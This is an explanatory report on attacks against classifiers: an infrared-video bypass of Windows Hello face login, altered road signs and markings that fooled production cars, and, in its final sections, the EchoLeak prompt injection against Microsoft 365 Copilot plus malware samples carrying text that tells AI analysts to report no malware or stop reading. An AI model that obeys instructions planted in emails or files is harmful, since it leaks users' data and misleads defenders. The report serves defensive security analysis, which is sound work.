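Windows Hello is the part of Windows that lets people sign in with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. An attacker trying to fool its face login can see whether the login succeeds, but not the model's scores. In 2024 three researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore got past it without the model or a copy of it. They recorded a person's face in infrared light and played the video to the laptop's camera on a screen they had rebuilt for less than $400. Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) report in *Red Bleed* that this worked for all 22 volunteers. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-26644, in April 2025.

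Security engineers call this a presentation attack, which means showing a biometric sensor a fake or a recording instead of the living person. The attacker changes only what the camera captures, not the software.

### Matching and liveness

Face login must check whose face is in front of the camera (matching) and whether a living person is there (liveness). According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, the software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and checks that the person is facing the device to within 15 degrees. It then takes thousands of samples around the landmarks, records the contrasts between light and dark, and compares the result with the record it made when the owner set up face login. The software accepts the face if the similarity between the two crosses a learned threshold.

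Microsoft puts the false-acceptance rate below 1 in 100,000 and says that the software recognises the owner in more than 95% of attempts. The false-acceptance rate is the chance that the software will mistake a random person who gets hold of the laptop for its owner. An attacker with a video of the owner is in a different position, because the face on the screen is the right one. The chance of a break-in is

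P(break-in) = P(face matches) × P(image passes as live, given that it matches).

A stranger using their own face is very likely to pass the liveness check, but the probability that the system matches their face to the owner's is below 0.00001, so the attempt almost always fails. A good video of the owner is very likely to match, so only the liveness check can stop that attack.

Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements* set strict targets for matching and include a formula for the number of comparisons needed to support a claimed false-acceptance rate. A rate of 0.001% at 96% confidence requires 2.5 million comparisons. But comparisons between strangers don't test whether the system would accept a recording of the owner. Under the same requirements, makers of fingerprint sensors must include defences against presentation attacks, but the entry for faces lists only the false-acceptance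 rate and the rate at which the owner gets in.

### Why nobody expected an infrared video

Microsoft chose near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, partly for convenience. The laptop lights the face with its own infrared lamps, so the camera gets much the same picture in a dark room as beside a bright window.

Infrared also defeats the easiest fakes. A phone that displays the owner's photograph gives off visible light, which an infrared camera doesn't register. Microsoft's example infrared pictures show no face when the camera is pointed at a photo or an LCD, the ordinary type of flat screen.

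The assumption was correct for ordinary screens. Deeg (2018), in *Biometricks*, tested a tablet and an old television, and the infrared camera could not detect the image on either. But the assumption held only because manufacturers had no reason to sell an infrared screen, whose picture people can't see. Hu and colleagues built one from parts anyone can buy, and in their conference talk they put the cost of the materials at about $356.

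Microsoft had claimed only that infrared helps prevent "the most accessible attacks", and an attack using a home-made infrared display is not one of those. But the default settings of Windows Hello did little to stop an attacker who was willing to build one.

### The experiment

Hu and colleagues enrolled 22 volunteers on a Windows 11 laptop with the default face-login settings. The volunteers were men and women from seven countries, aged from their twenties to their sixties. They recorded each volunteer in infrared for 6.6 seconds, then played each recording 20 times to each of three camera modules, one each from HP, Dell and Lenovo. All 1,320 attempts unlocked the laptop.

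Lower-resolution video worked less often, opening the Lenovo module in only 55% of attempts in an earlier test on one volunteer. A still infrared photograph did not work reliably. Hu and colleagues believe Microsoft had added a check for changes over time after earlier attacks with photographs.

The infrared recording would be harder for an attacker to get than the screen, because making it requires an infrared camera and infrared lighting close to the target's face. Colour video is much easier to find, on social media or in a video call, so the researchers trained a generative model to convert it to infrared and tested the results on the HP module. The model still needed at least one matched pair of pictures of the target, one in colour and one in infrared.

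| What the camera saw | Matched pairs of the target | Modules | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captured infrared video | none | HP, Dell, Lenovo | 100% |
| Generated infrared video | nine | HP | 97.73% |
| Generated infrared video | one | HP | 61.25% |

Generated video succeeded in 430 of 440 attempts (97.73%), with 20 attempts for each of 22 people. Hu and colleagues give 97.93% in their introduction, which is probably a misprint because no whole number of successes out of 440 produces that figure. All ten failures came from one volunteer, a white American, for whom the attack worked only half the time. The researchers suspect this was because their training pictures showed almost exclusively people from Asia, so poor training coverage may have limited the attack as well as the defence.

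The rate for a single pair doesn't match a whole number of successes in 440 attempts either, because 269 would be 61.14% and 270 would be 61.36%. It would match 49 out of 80 or 245 out of 400, so the researchers may have tested fewer volunteers with a single pair. The attack evidently can work with one pair, but the exact rate is uncertain.

An intruder can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeded 61.25% of the time, the chance of at least one success in three would be

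1 − 0.3875³ ≈ 94%.

That is probably too high. In the test with nine pairs, all the failures involved the same person. If failures with one pair cluster in the same way, some owners would be fairly safe no matter how often the intruder tried, while others would have almost no protection.

Photographs from social media were therefore not enough in these tests, which makes the attack much less practical against a stranger. Hu and colleagues expect that a larger collection of training pictures would remove the need for a matched pair. They could not test this because they had pictures of only 725 people besides the volunteers and found no better public collection.

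### How much 22 successes can prove

A success rate of 100% in a small group doesn't mean that the attack works on everyone. Suppose that it works on a share p of all users, and that the volunteers are an independent sample of them. The chance that it works on all 22 is p²². The lowest value of p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

p²² = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 0.87.

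With 95% confidence, the attack works on more than about 87% of people. The 1,320 attempts are not independent, because twenty attempts on one face provide little evidence about other faces, and all three camera modules fed the same Windows software. Treating the attempts as independent would wrongly raise the lower limit to 99.8%.

The 87% figure has limitations too. The volunteers were whoever the researchers could recruit rather than a random sample of Windows users. They also cooperated, so the recordings were well lit and showed the face from the front. An attacker who filmed a target secretly would probably succeed less often.

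The default setting is still vulnerable. Even 87% is 87,000 times the 1-in-100,000 rate that Microsoft gives for a random person. A buyer who took the published rate as a measure of security against a determined intruder would have greatly underestimated the risk.

### A gap in coverage

Hu and colleagues had to treat the software as a black box, so the reason for the failure is partly inferred. Its engineers probably believed that no screen could show infrared video, and so collected no examples of it. A classifier trained without such examples can't learn how a replayed face differs from a real one. The examples would have been missing from the test set too, so testing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

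Hu and colleagues compared infrared images of real and replayed faces and noticed visible differences, which they suggest a detector could use. If they are right, the camera captured enough information for a liveness check to learn to catch at least this version of the attack.

An average miss rate can hide the gap even after someone finds it. If type i makes up a share sᵢ of the test attacks and the product misses a share mᵢ of that type, the average miss rate is

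m = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₖmₖ.

In a hypothetical test with 600 printed photographs and 400 masks, the product accepts five, a miss rate of 0.5%. The test includes no infrared screens, so the miss rate is unaffected by the fact that the product would accept every one. If the testers add ten attacks with an infrared screen and all ten succeed, the miss rate rises only to 15 out of 1,010, or about 1.5%. A manager who saw only that number might well approve the product.

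Testing with more printed photographs and masks would not have helped. Microsoft recognises the general problem in its account of how it measures accuracy, where it warns of "bias errors" that arise when the data don't represent the conditions in which people use the product, such as lighting, angle and distance. A company can sample these conditions by observing honest customers, but not the ones that attackers create.

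### What a pass in a biometric attack test covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing biometric systems against presentation attacks, avoids the averaging problem by calculating a separate error rate for each type of fake:

error rate for a type = attacks of that type accepted ÷ attacks of that type attempted.

The invented test would list infrared screens on a separate line, with a rate of 100%. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, uses the same principle. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), laboratories count how often a product accepts each type of fake. They test false acceptance of strangers separately, according to the contents of *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024).

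Passing a laboratory's test covers only the types of fake that the laboratory used. The FIDO Alliance lists types of fake to test for faces and fingerprints, which makes results comparable between laboratories, but the list can't include fakes that everyone believes to be impossible. Before 2024, a laboratory would have had little reason to build an infrared display.

The number of people in a test also limits what a pass can prove. In 2017 the FIDO Alliance raised the number of test subjects for presentation attacks from 4 to 10. If an attack fails on all ten, the reasoning used for the 22 volunteers gives an upper limit of

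1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

on the share of people it could work on. A clean result with ten people is therefore compatible with an attack that opens one laptop in five.

Test results also depend on settings. The same version of Windows Hello resisted the infrared screen with one option switched on but not with it off, so a laboratory could truthfully have reported either result.

### The setting that stopped the attack

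The option was enhanced anti-spoofing, which makes Windows Hello use the laptop's colour camera as well as the infrared one. Hu and colleagues could not bypass it. Their screen showed a face in infrared but did not give the colour camera a good picture of one.

This second control is useful because it fails for different reasons than the infrared check. But signing in takes longer and requires decent light, and Microsoft warns on a support page that the option may cause problems "in darkened rooms". Owners who keep a privacy cover over the colour camera would also have to open it. Microsoft left the option off by default, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

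Some systems avoid this trade-off with extra hardware. Apple's Face ID projects a pattern of light onto the face and measures its shape, which a flat screen doesn't match. Hu and colleagues say their attack cannot break Face ID or other systems that capture depth. They also warn that iris and palm scanners that rely on infrared could be vulnerable to it. This is plausible for scanners without a good liveness check, but the researchers tested only Windows Hello.

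### Disclosure and severity

Unlike Skylight, which had given Cylance no warning, the researchers told Microsoft, HP, Dell and Lenovo about the attack as soon as they had confirmed it, on 25 September 2024. The three laptop makers left the repair to Microsoft, which confirmed the behaviour in January 2025 and planned a fix for June. Microsoft released the patch early, on 8 April, about six and a half months after the first report. The researchers had agreed to publish nothing until Microsoft had dealt with the problem, and they presented their paper in August.

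MITRE's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a medium CVSS score of 5.1. The attack is complex, and the attacker has to be at the computer. In its advisory, which the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL reprints as *MSRC_CVE-2025-26644* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw "Important", considers exploitation less likely and records no attacks. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-1039, the entry for classifiers that handle adversarial input badly, whereas Deeg filed a similar bypass under spoofing in 2017.

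The score includes a high impact on integrity, meaning that an intruder can alter data, but none on confidentiality. This is hard to understand, because anyone who signs in as the owner can presumably read the owner's files too. Rating the impact on confidentiality as high would raise the score to 6.7, which is still medium.

### What the patch changed

In its release notes for Windows 11, Microsoft (2025) states that face login now requires the colour camera to see a face. In effect, this requires everyone to use a second camera, much as enhanced anti-spoofing had done for users who switched it on. In the notes, Microsoft doesn't say whether the software also checks that the face seen by the colour camera is the owner's.

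Users lost the ability to sign in with their face in the dark, one of the main advantages of infrared. Microsoft described failures in low light or with a covered lens as "a design change for enhanced security". People could still use a PIN or a fingerprint, but many took the change for a bug. TechRadar quoted a user whose camera had worked with its privacy cover closed until the update, and suggested that removing the update seemed to be the only solution, though this would also have removed the month's other security fixes.

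Windows Latest (2025) reproduced the problem on an HP laptop and reported that some users could restore face login by switching off the colour camera. If so, the patched software may fall back to infrared alone on those computers. An intruder at the lock screen can't normally change that setting, but an owner who turns the camera off to sign in at night may undo the patch.

Microsoft could have made such workarounds less tempting by explaining the change better. As heise online's *Windows* noted, the company did not explain how an attacker could impersonate someone. Windows 10 users had even less information at first, because Microsoft added the line about colour cameras only on 12 June, two months after the patch, according to the change log in its *April 8, 2025—KB5055518 (OS Builds 19044.5737 and 19045.5737)* (2025). Microsoft had a reason to withhold details of the attack while customers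 were still updating, but it could have told them what they would lose without revealing those details.

### The printed photograph of 2017

Windows Hello had failed in a similar way before. In December 2017, Matthias Deeg and Philipp Buchegger of SySS, a German security firm, reported that they had unlocked Windows 10 computers with a printed infrared photograph of the owner. Ordinary screens did not work in Deeg's tests, but certain kinds of print were visible to the infrared camera, so Microsoft's assumption about photos and screens was already wrong about photos.

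SySS tested several versions of Windows 10. On a Microsoft Surface Pro 4, the results depended on both the version and the setting:

| Windows 10 version | Default setting | Enhanced anti-spoofing on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1607 | unlocked | unlocked |
| 1703 | unlocked | stayed locked |
| 1709 | unlocked | stayed locked |

On a Dell laptop with an external camera that did not support enhanced anti-spoofing, the photograph worked on every version tested. Even with the right hardware, if the owner had set up face login on an old version of Windows, the photograph still worked after an update until the owner set it up again. SySS advised customers to update Windows, turn on enhanced anti-spoofing and then set up face login again.

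Anyone who followed this advice and kept the option on would also have been safe from the infrared screen nearly seven years later. In the default setting, Microsoft seems to have dealt only with the particular fake, a still infrared photograph. By 2024 such a photograph no longer worked reliably, but the software still relied on one camera, and an attacker who could make the photograph move got in. There were real reasons to leave the option off in 2018, because many owners would have disliked losing face login in the dark and some cameras could not have supported the stricter check. In 2025, however, Microsoft accepted that face login would no longer work in the dark.

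In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk bypassed Windows Hello in a different way, with a USB device that posed as a camera. According to Windows Central's *Researchers bypassed Windows Hello, but you probably don't have to worry*, the attacker needed special hardware, access to the computer and an infrared image of the owner. Microsoft issued an update that July and offers a setting that blocks external cameras. That setting would not have stopped the 2025 attack, because the researchers behind it could hold the infrared screen in front of a laptop's built-in camera.

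In 2018 Deeg asked whether someone could fool both cameras at once, with one image in infrared and another in colour. Hu and colleagues did not try this. The patch makes an attack harder, since the two images would have to appear together and probably match, but ordinary screens can already produce the colour image.

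## Traffic signs: laboratory attacks and production cars

MITRE's CWE-1039 gives the example of an attacker who alters road signs or surface markings so that autonomous vehicles misread them and do something dangerous. A car that misreads a sign has more chances to avoid trouble than Windows Hello, which unlocks a laptop for an intruder as soon as it wrongly accepts their face. Later camera frames may correct the car's mistake, and the driver can see the sign too.

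Researchers have tested altered signs and altered markings on production cars. The signs fooled the sign recognition in some cars, but the tests did not show that this made any car do something dangerous. Altered markings led a Tesla into the oncoming lane on a closed course. The tests therefore support MITRE's example better for markings than for signs. All of these cars were built for a driver who stays in charge.

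### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that resembled graffiti, to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They had trained the classifier themselves on 17 common US signs, and it was right on 91% of its test images. This was a white-box attack, meaning they knew everything about the classifier.

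The classifier misread the sign as the researchers intended at all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they photographed. When they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, the classifier misread 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Stickers made for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of the still images and 87.5% of the video frames.

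Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. In four of the 15 still images, the first classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was below 50%, and in one of them it was 37%, compared with 31% for "Stop". A product that ignored low-confidence results might not have reported the false speed limit in those four cases, but it would still have missed the stop sign.

The researchers cropped each image by hand, so neither classifier had to find the sign. A car needs an object detector, a program that locates signs in the whole scene. The stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which cites *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method also fooled detectors.

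### Printed speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car. They drove it around a test track in the Negev desert, past a mixture of ordinary and altered signs. They had no access to the car's model, so they designed the altered signs using substitute models.

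About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. Morgulis and colleagues had started with about 1,500 designs and printed only a small selection that had already fooled a different laboratory classifier from more than 90% of the viewing positions they tried. The 40% is therefore the success rate of their best candidates. Most of these still failed on the road, which shows how much less effective an attack can be against a car than against a laboratory model.

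An attack's success rate also depends on how researchers define success. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the car misread the sign or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, because they considered that a valid way to deal with a doctored sign. Researchers who study how to hide signs count the same outcome as a success.

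### Road markings and a Tesla

Lane markings affect a self-steering car more directly than signs do, because the car steers between them. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on Tesla's lane recognition, one to hide a real lane line and one to create a false one.

Tencent Keen Security Lab found it difficult to hide a lane line from Tesla's system. Patches around the line worked, but the researchers judged that a driver would notice them. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines, which would have taught it to recognise a lane from incomplete evidence. They then tested whether it would also accept a few small marks as a lane. It accepted inconspicuous stickers at an intersection, and the car, which was steering itself, drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

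If the researchers were right about the training data, better coverage of damaged lines reduced one error and may have increased another.

CERT/CC notes that the test took place on a closed road course. It also notes that in January 2020 other researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, for example from a drone. A projection can disappear after the car has passed, so it leaves less evidence than stickers.

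### Four production cars

A test on one car cannot show how common a flaw is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They presented the results, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

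Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from cars by putting stickers on them. They designed stickers with each of three published attack methods on two substitute models, which gave six attacks for each sign that a car could recognise. They ran each attack three times. The last column of the table shows whether the car remembered a sign after it had disappeared from view.

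| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembers signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. In the original papers, the three methods had an average success rate of 51.6% against models other than the ones they were designed on. Those rates predicted the results on the cars poorly. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed every time, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

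Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of any single combination. By the reasoning used for the Windows Hello volunteers, an attack that fails all three times could still have a success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%.

The pattern across combinations is more informative, because each attack either worked all three times or never. If every run had an independent 6.67% chance of success, a given combination would succeed three times in a row with a probability of

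0.0667³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the chance of seeing this even once among 30 combinations would be below 1%. Success evidently depended on the match between a particular design and a particular car. The low average is therefore little comfort to owners of C2, since stickers that fool one car would probably fool others with the same software.

Wang and colleagues could not explain why C2 was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older model. They reported their findings to the manufacturers of all four cars.

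They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every model sold by five brands, and they tested only four of them. On the same sales figures, those four brands account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they did not test. One model also may not represent the rest of its brand.

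### Combining several frames

A car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify one of every few frames and take a majority vote. A stricter rule would accept a sign only if all the frames agree.

Suppose an altered sign makes the model output a particular wrong label in 30% of frames, and the car examines five frames before deciding. If the errors are independent, requiring all five frames to agree reduces the chance that the car accepts the wrong label from 30% to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Requiring at least three to agree reduces it to about 16%.

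But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because every frame shows the same stickers to the same model through the same camera, usually in similar light. Stickers that suit those conditions will tend to work in frame after frame. The next table compares three cases with the same average error rate. In the middle case, the model misreads 80% of frames on a third of approaches and 5% of frames on the rest.

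| How errors occur | Wrong in one frame | Wrong in at least three of five | Wrong in all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| In clusters | 30% | 31% | 11% |
| Identically in all frames | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When errors cluster, the majority vote gives no benefit, and requiring unanimity is about 45 times less effective than it would be if errors were independent. Some signs fooled Harman's test car on almost every lap, which suggests that real errors cluster.

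A majority vote can even help the attacker. If the model misclassifies 84.8% of frames, as it did with the stickers on the stop sign, and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames raises the chance of a wrong decision to about 97%. Requiring all five frames to agree would lower it to about 44%.

Requiring all five frames to agree makes real signs easier to hide. If stickers conceal a stop sign in each frame with an independent probability of 30%, the car detects it in all five frames on only 17% of approaches, and the attack succeeds on the other 83%.

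### Cars that remember

Some carmakers use the opposite rule, and their cars accept a sign after a single clear sighting. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only once they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking between frames typically lasts less than three seconds.

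To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign:

m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise one. If an attack succeeds with probability x in each stretch, independently, then

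chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If x is 50% and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. Tencent's researchers also found it easier to create a lane than to hide one, although they tested a different part of the car's software.

The formula shows why an average over frames can mislead. One of the three hiding methods concealed the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly have registered this one before the stickers began to work well. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of such memory for all three methods, using laboratory models and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the methods succeeded in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames, but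 in only 5.2% to 45.1% of approaches. Against models the attacker had not seen, the average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches.

These calculations multiply the probabilities as if the stretches were independent. If successes cluster, hiding a sign is easier than calculated and planting one is harder.

Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the real cars. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, while C2, the only car that was fooled, had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor, which is all their evidence supports.

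The low test speed may also have favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it. To hide the sign, stickers must then work in every half-second stretch of the approach. If they work in 90% of stretches, and each stretch is independent, they hide the sign on about 57% of approaches at 25 mph (about five stretches) but only 6% at 5 mph (about 27 stretches). Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, but some of the attacks that failed on the roof might work at normal speed.

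A car that remembers a sign after one sighting is therefore harder to attack by hiding signs but easier to attack with fake ones. The carmaker could require several sightings before the car stores a sign, or have the car check the sign against a map, which would not list a fake stop sign. Wang and colleagues searched manuals and websites and found no evidence that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources, but those materials may not mention it.

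### From a misread sign to a collision

A model error, a wrong decision by the car and actual harm are separate events with separate rates. The chance of harm is

P(harm) = P(wrong decision) × P(car or driver acts on it) × P(action causes harm),

where each factor assumes that the previous event has happened. The share of frames that a model misreads is not in the formula. It affects the first factor, but voting and memory can make that factor much smaller or larger than the error rate per frame.

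In a hypothetical case, a car misses a doctored stop sign on half of its approaches, the driver also overlooks the sign one time in 100, and there is cross traffic one time in ten. The result is a dangerous crossing on one approach in 2,000. If the car drives itself and nobody is watching, the rate rises to one in 20 with the same classifier, because no driver is there to catch its errors.

The sign experiments measured at most the first factor. Morgulis and colleagues recorded which speed limit the car's sign recognition reported, and Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Neither team measured whether the car or a driver then did anything wrong.

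Tencent Keen Security Lab went further and used stickers to change where a Tesla drove. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override the steering at any time and should always be ready to. The driver is a useful second control, but Tesla's argument depends on the driver being attentive and having time to react, and it would not apply to a driverless car.

The same researchers also showed that a wrong decision can be nearly harmless. They made the Tesla's automatic wipers start in dry weather by displaying a pattern on a television screen in front of the windscreen. The car acted on the classifier's error, but the driver could switch the wipers to manual.

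The effect of an error also depends on how the rest of the car responds. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) describe an attacker who tries to stop a self-driving car by making its camera detect an obstacle that isn't there. A cautious car slows down and stops, but a car designed to keep traffic moving drives around the false obstacle. The model is theoretical and they have not tested it on real cars, but it explains why an attacker who can fool a classifier may still be unable to control the vehicle.

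Tesla said in its 2019 reply that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Tencent's research. This evidence about attacks outside the laboratory covers only one manufacturer, up to 2019, and only what Tesla could detect. A driver whose car missed a doctored sign might never have known why.

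## Language models as filters: Microsoft 365 Copilot and a malware sample addressed to an AI

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of writing that answers questions and follows requests in ordinary language. Companies now build assistants on such models and let them read email, web pages and files from strangers. If a stranger's text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Microsoft (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection and says it is among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities people report to the company. The injected text can give the model a new task, whereas stickers on a stop sign can only change the label that a car's classifier gives the sign.

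The assistant joins the user's request and the outside text into a single input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the outside text. An injected instruction can be phrased in countless ways and in any language, so programmers cannot check for it against a fixed format, as they can with a date or a postcode. Vendors therefore put a classifier in front of the assistant to judge whether a text contains an injection. Some security products also use a language model to judge suspicious programs, because it can often explain their code in seconds. Like an ordinary classifier, the language model can mislabel what it examines, but it can also follow instructions written there.

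### What the injection filter in Copilot had to decide

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can open, and passes the relevant material to a language model. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can send an employee an email, which Copilot may later retrieve to answer a question.

Microsoft's filter had to detect whether such a message contained instructions for Copilot. Business email is full of instructions meant for people, so a request alone doesn't show that a message is an attack. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs wrote a hostile email that the filter passed as harmless. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the vulnerability was designated CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers such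 emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. He adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so these filters have poor training coverage.

"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message.

### Misclassification and access design

The classifier's miss exposed nothing by itself. Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace in *EchoLeak* how the attack also got past two later safeguards. They used only public information and did not reproduce the attack.

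| Stage | Safeguard | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email reaches the model | Injection classifier | Misclassification |
| The model reads it together with internal files | No effective separation | Access design |
| Copilot writes its answer | Removal of links to outside sites | Incomplete rule |
| The browser displays the answer | List of permitted sites | Permissions too broad |

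Only the first of these is a classifier error. The others are familiar software security problems that turned the error into a leak. If Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, the attack "fails by design", as Reddy and Gujral put it, however badly the classifier performs. Ravia similarly objects that an "underprivileged email" from outside could draw on privileged data from inside.

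Other products had the same design. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and visit websites. The attack again combined hostile text, private data and a way to send the data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Microsoft's own filing also focuses on the design. Spain's cybersecurity institute keeps a copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which lists the flaw under CWE-77 (command injection). The current record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, uses the broader CWE-74 (injection). Both categories cover input that a program wrongly treats as commands, but not the classifier's miss.

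### What the attack exposed, and the fix

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the conversation so far, the documents it had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not leak files that Copilot had not retrieved, but the employee's own questions tended to make Copilot retrieve whatever they were working on.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NIST gave it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and agreed that the attacker needed no account and no help from the victim. Microsoft gave the higher score because, unlike NIST, it judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

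Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs by April, completed them on its own servers in May and published the record on 11 June 2025. In its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and customers need do nothing, but it doesn't say what it changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external email out of certain answers. These changes limit what a malicious email can do when the classifier misses it, even if the classifier doesn't improve.

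Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used earlier to stop the attack, whereas owners of Windows Hello laptops could switch on the second camera. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected. Nobody has contradicted this, but outsiders have little means of checking because the service runs on Microsoft's servers.

After the fix, Microsoft published another record in June 2026, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for a different flaw that it again classed as command injection. Microsoft did not say in the brief description whether a classifier was involved.

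### Malware with a message for an AI analyst

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal that contained a plain-English request for any AI examining the code to report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the security company's analysts gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the request and continued the analysis.

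Skylight had also added text to malware, but the meaning of the words was irrelevant to Cylance's model, whereas the 2025 sample's author was relying on an AI to understand the text.

The sample shows that somebody tried the idea, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work. Check Point Research tested one clumsily written passage on two models from one company, and it failed on both. By the reasoning used for the Windows Hello volunteers, that result is compatible with success against up to 78% of models, assuming the two were chosen at random. The malware also looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the collected files to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point Research could only speculate about the author's motives.

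Later samples look more serious. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a working backdoor for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages, apparently meant to make an AI tool treat its session as unreliable and stop. SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. ESET, another security company, found a script that a Russia-aligned group had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further.

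None of these reports shows that the text worked. SentinelLABS notes that VirusTotal's static engines had not detected the backdoor, but the fake messages target language models, so they probably aren't the reason. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of a similar trick, which found that conventional detection methods still work. The samples are better evidence that attackers now expect AI scanners. Laboratory results suggest that this expectation is worth taking seriously. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites a filter for such text that caught 20 of 20 attacks in one setting and 15 of 24 in another, but missed 13 of 20 once the attackers adapted to it.

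The 2025 sample was written to elicit a false verdict, while most of the later ones are meant to prevent any verdict. If a product treats a missing answer as approval, the model's refusal helps the attacker as much as a failure to detect the malware. If the product sends the file to another scanner or a person instead, the attacker gains nothing and may attract attention. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no language model have sole authority to declare code safe.

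### Limiting what a mistaken filter can expose

Microsoft separates defences that make an attack less likely, such as an injection classifier, from defences that rule out a particular result. The second kind includes denying the assistant access to certain files, blocking known routes for sending data out, and requiring the user to approve an action. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections", and it advises developers on a guidance page to assume that injection is inevitable.

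The argument for this approach can be put as a product. If each successful attack exposes different data, then

expected loss = n × m × L,

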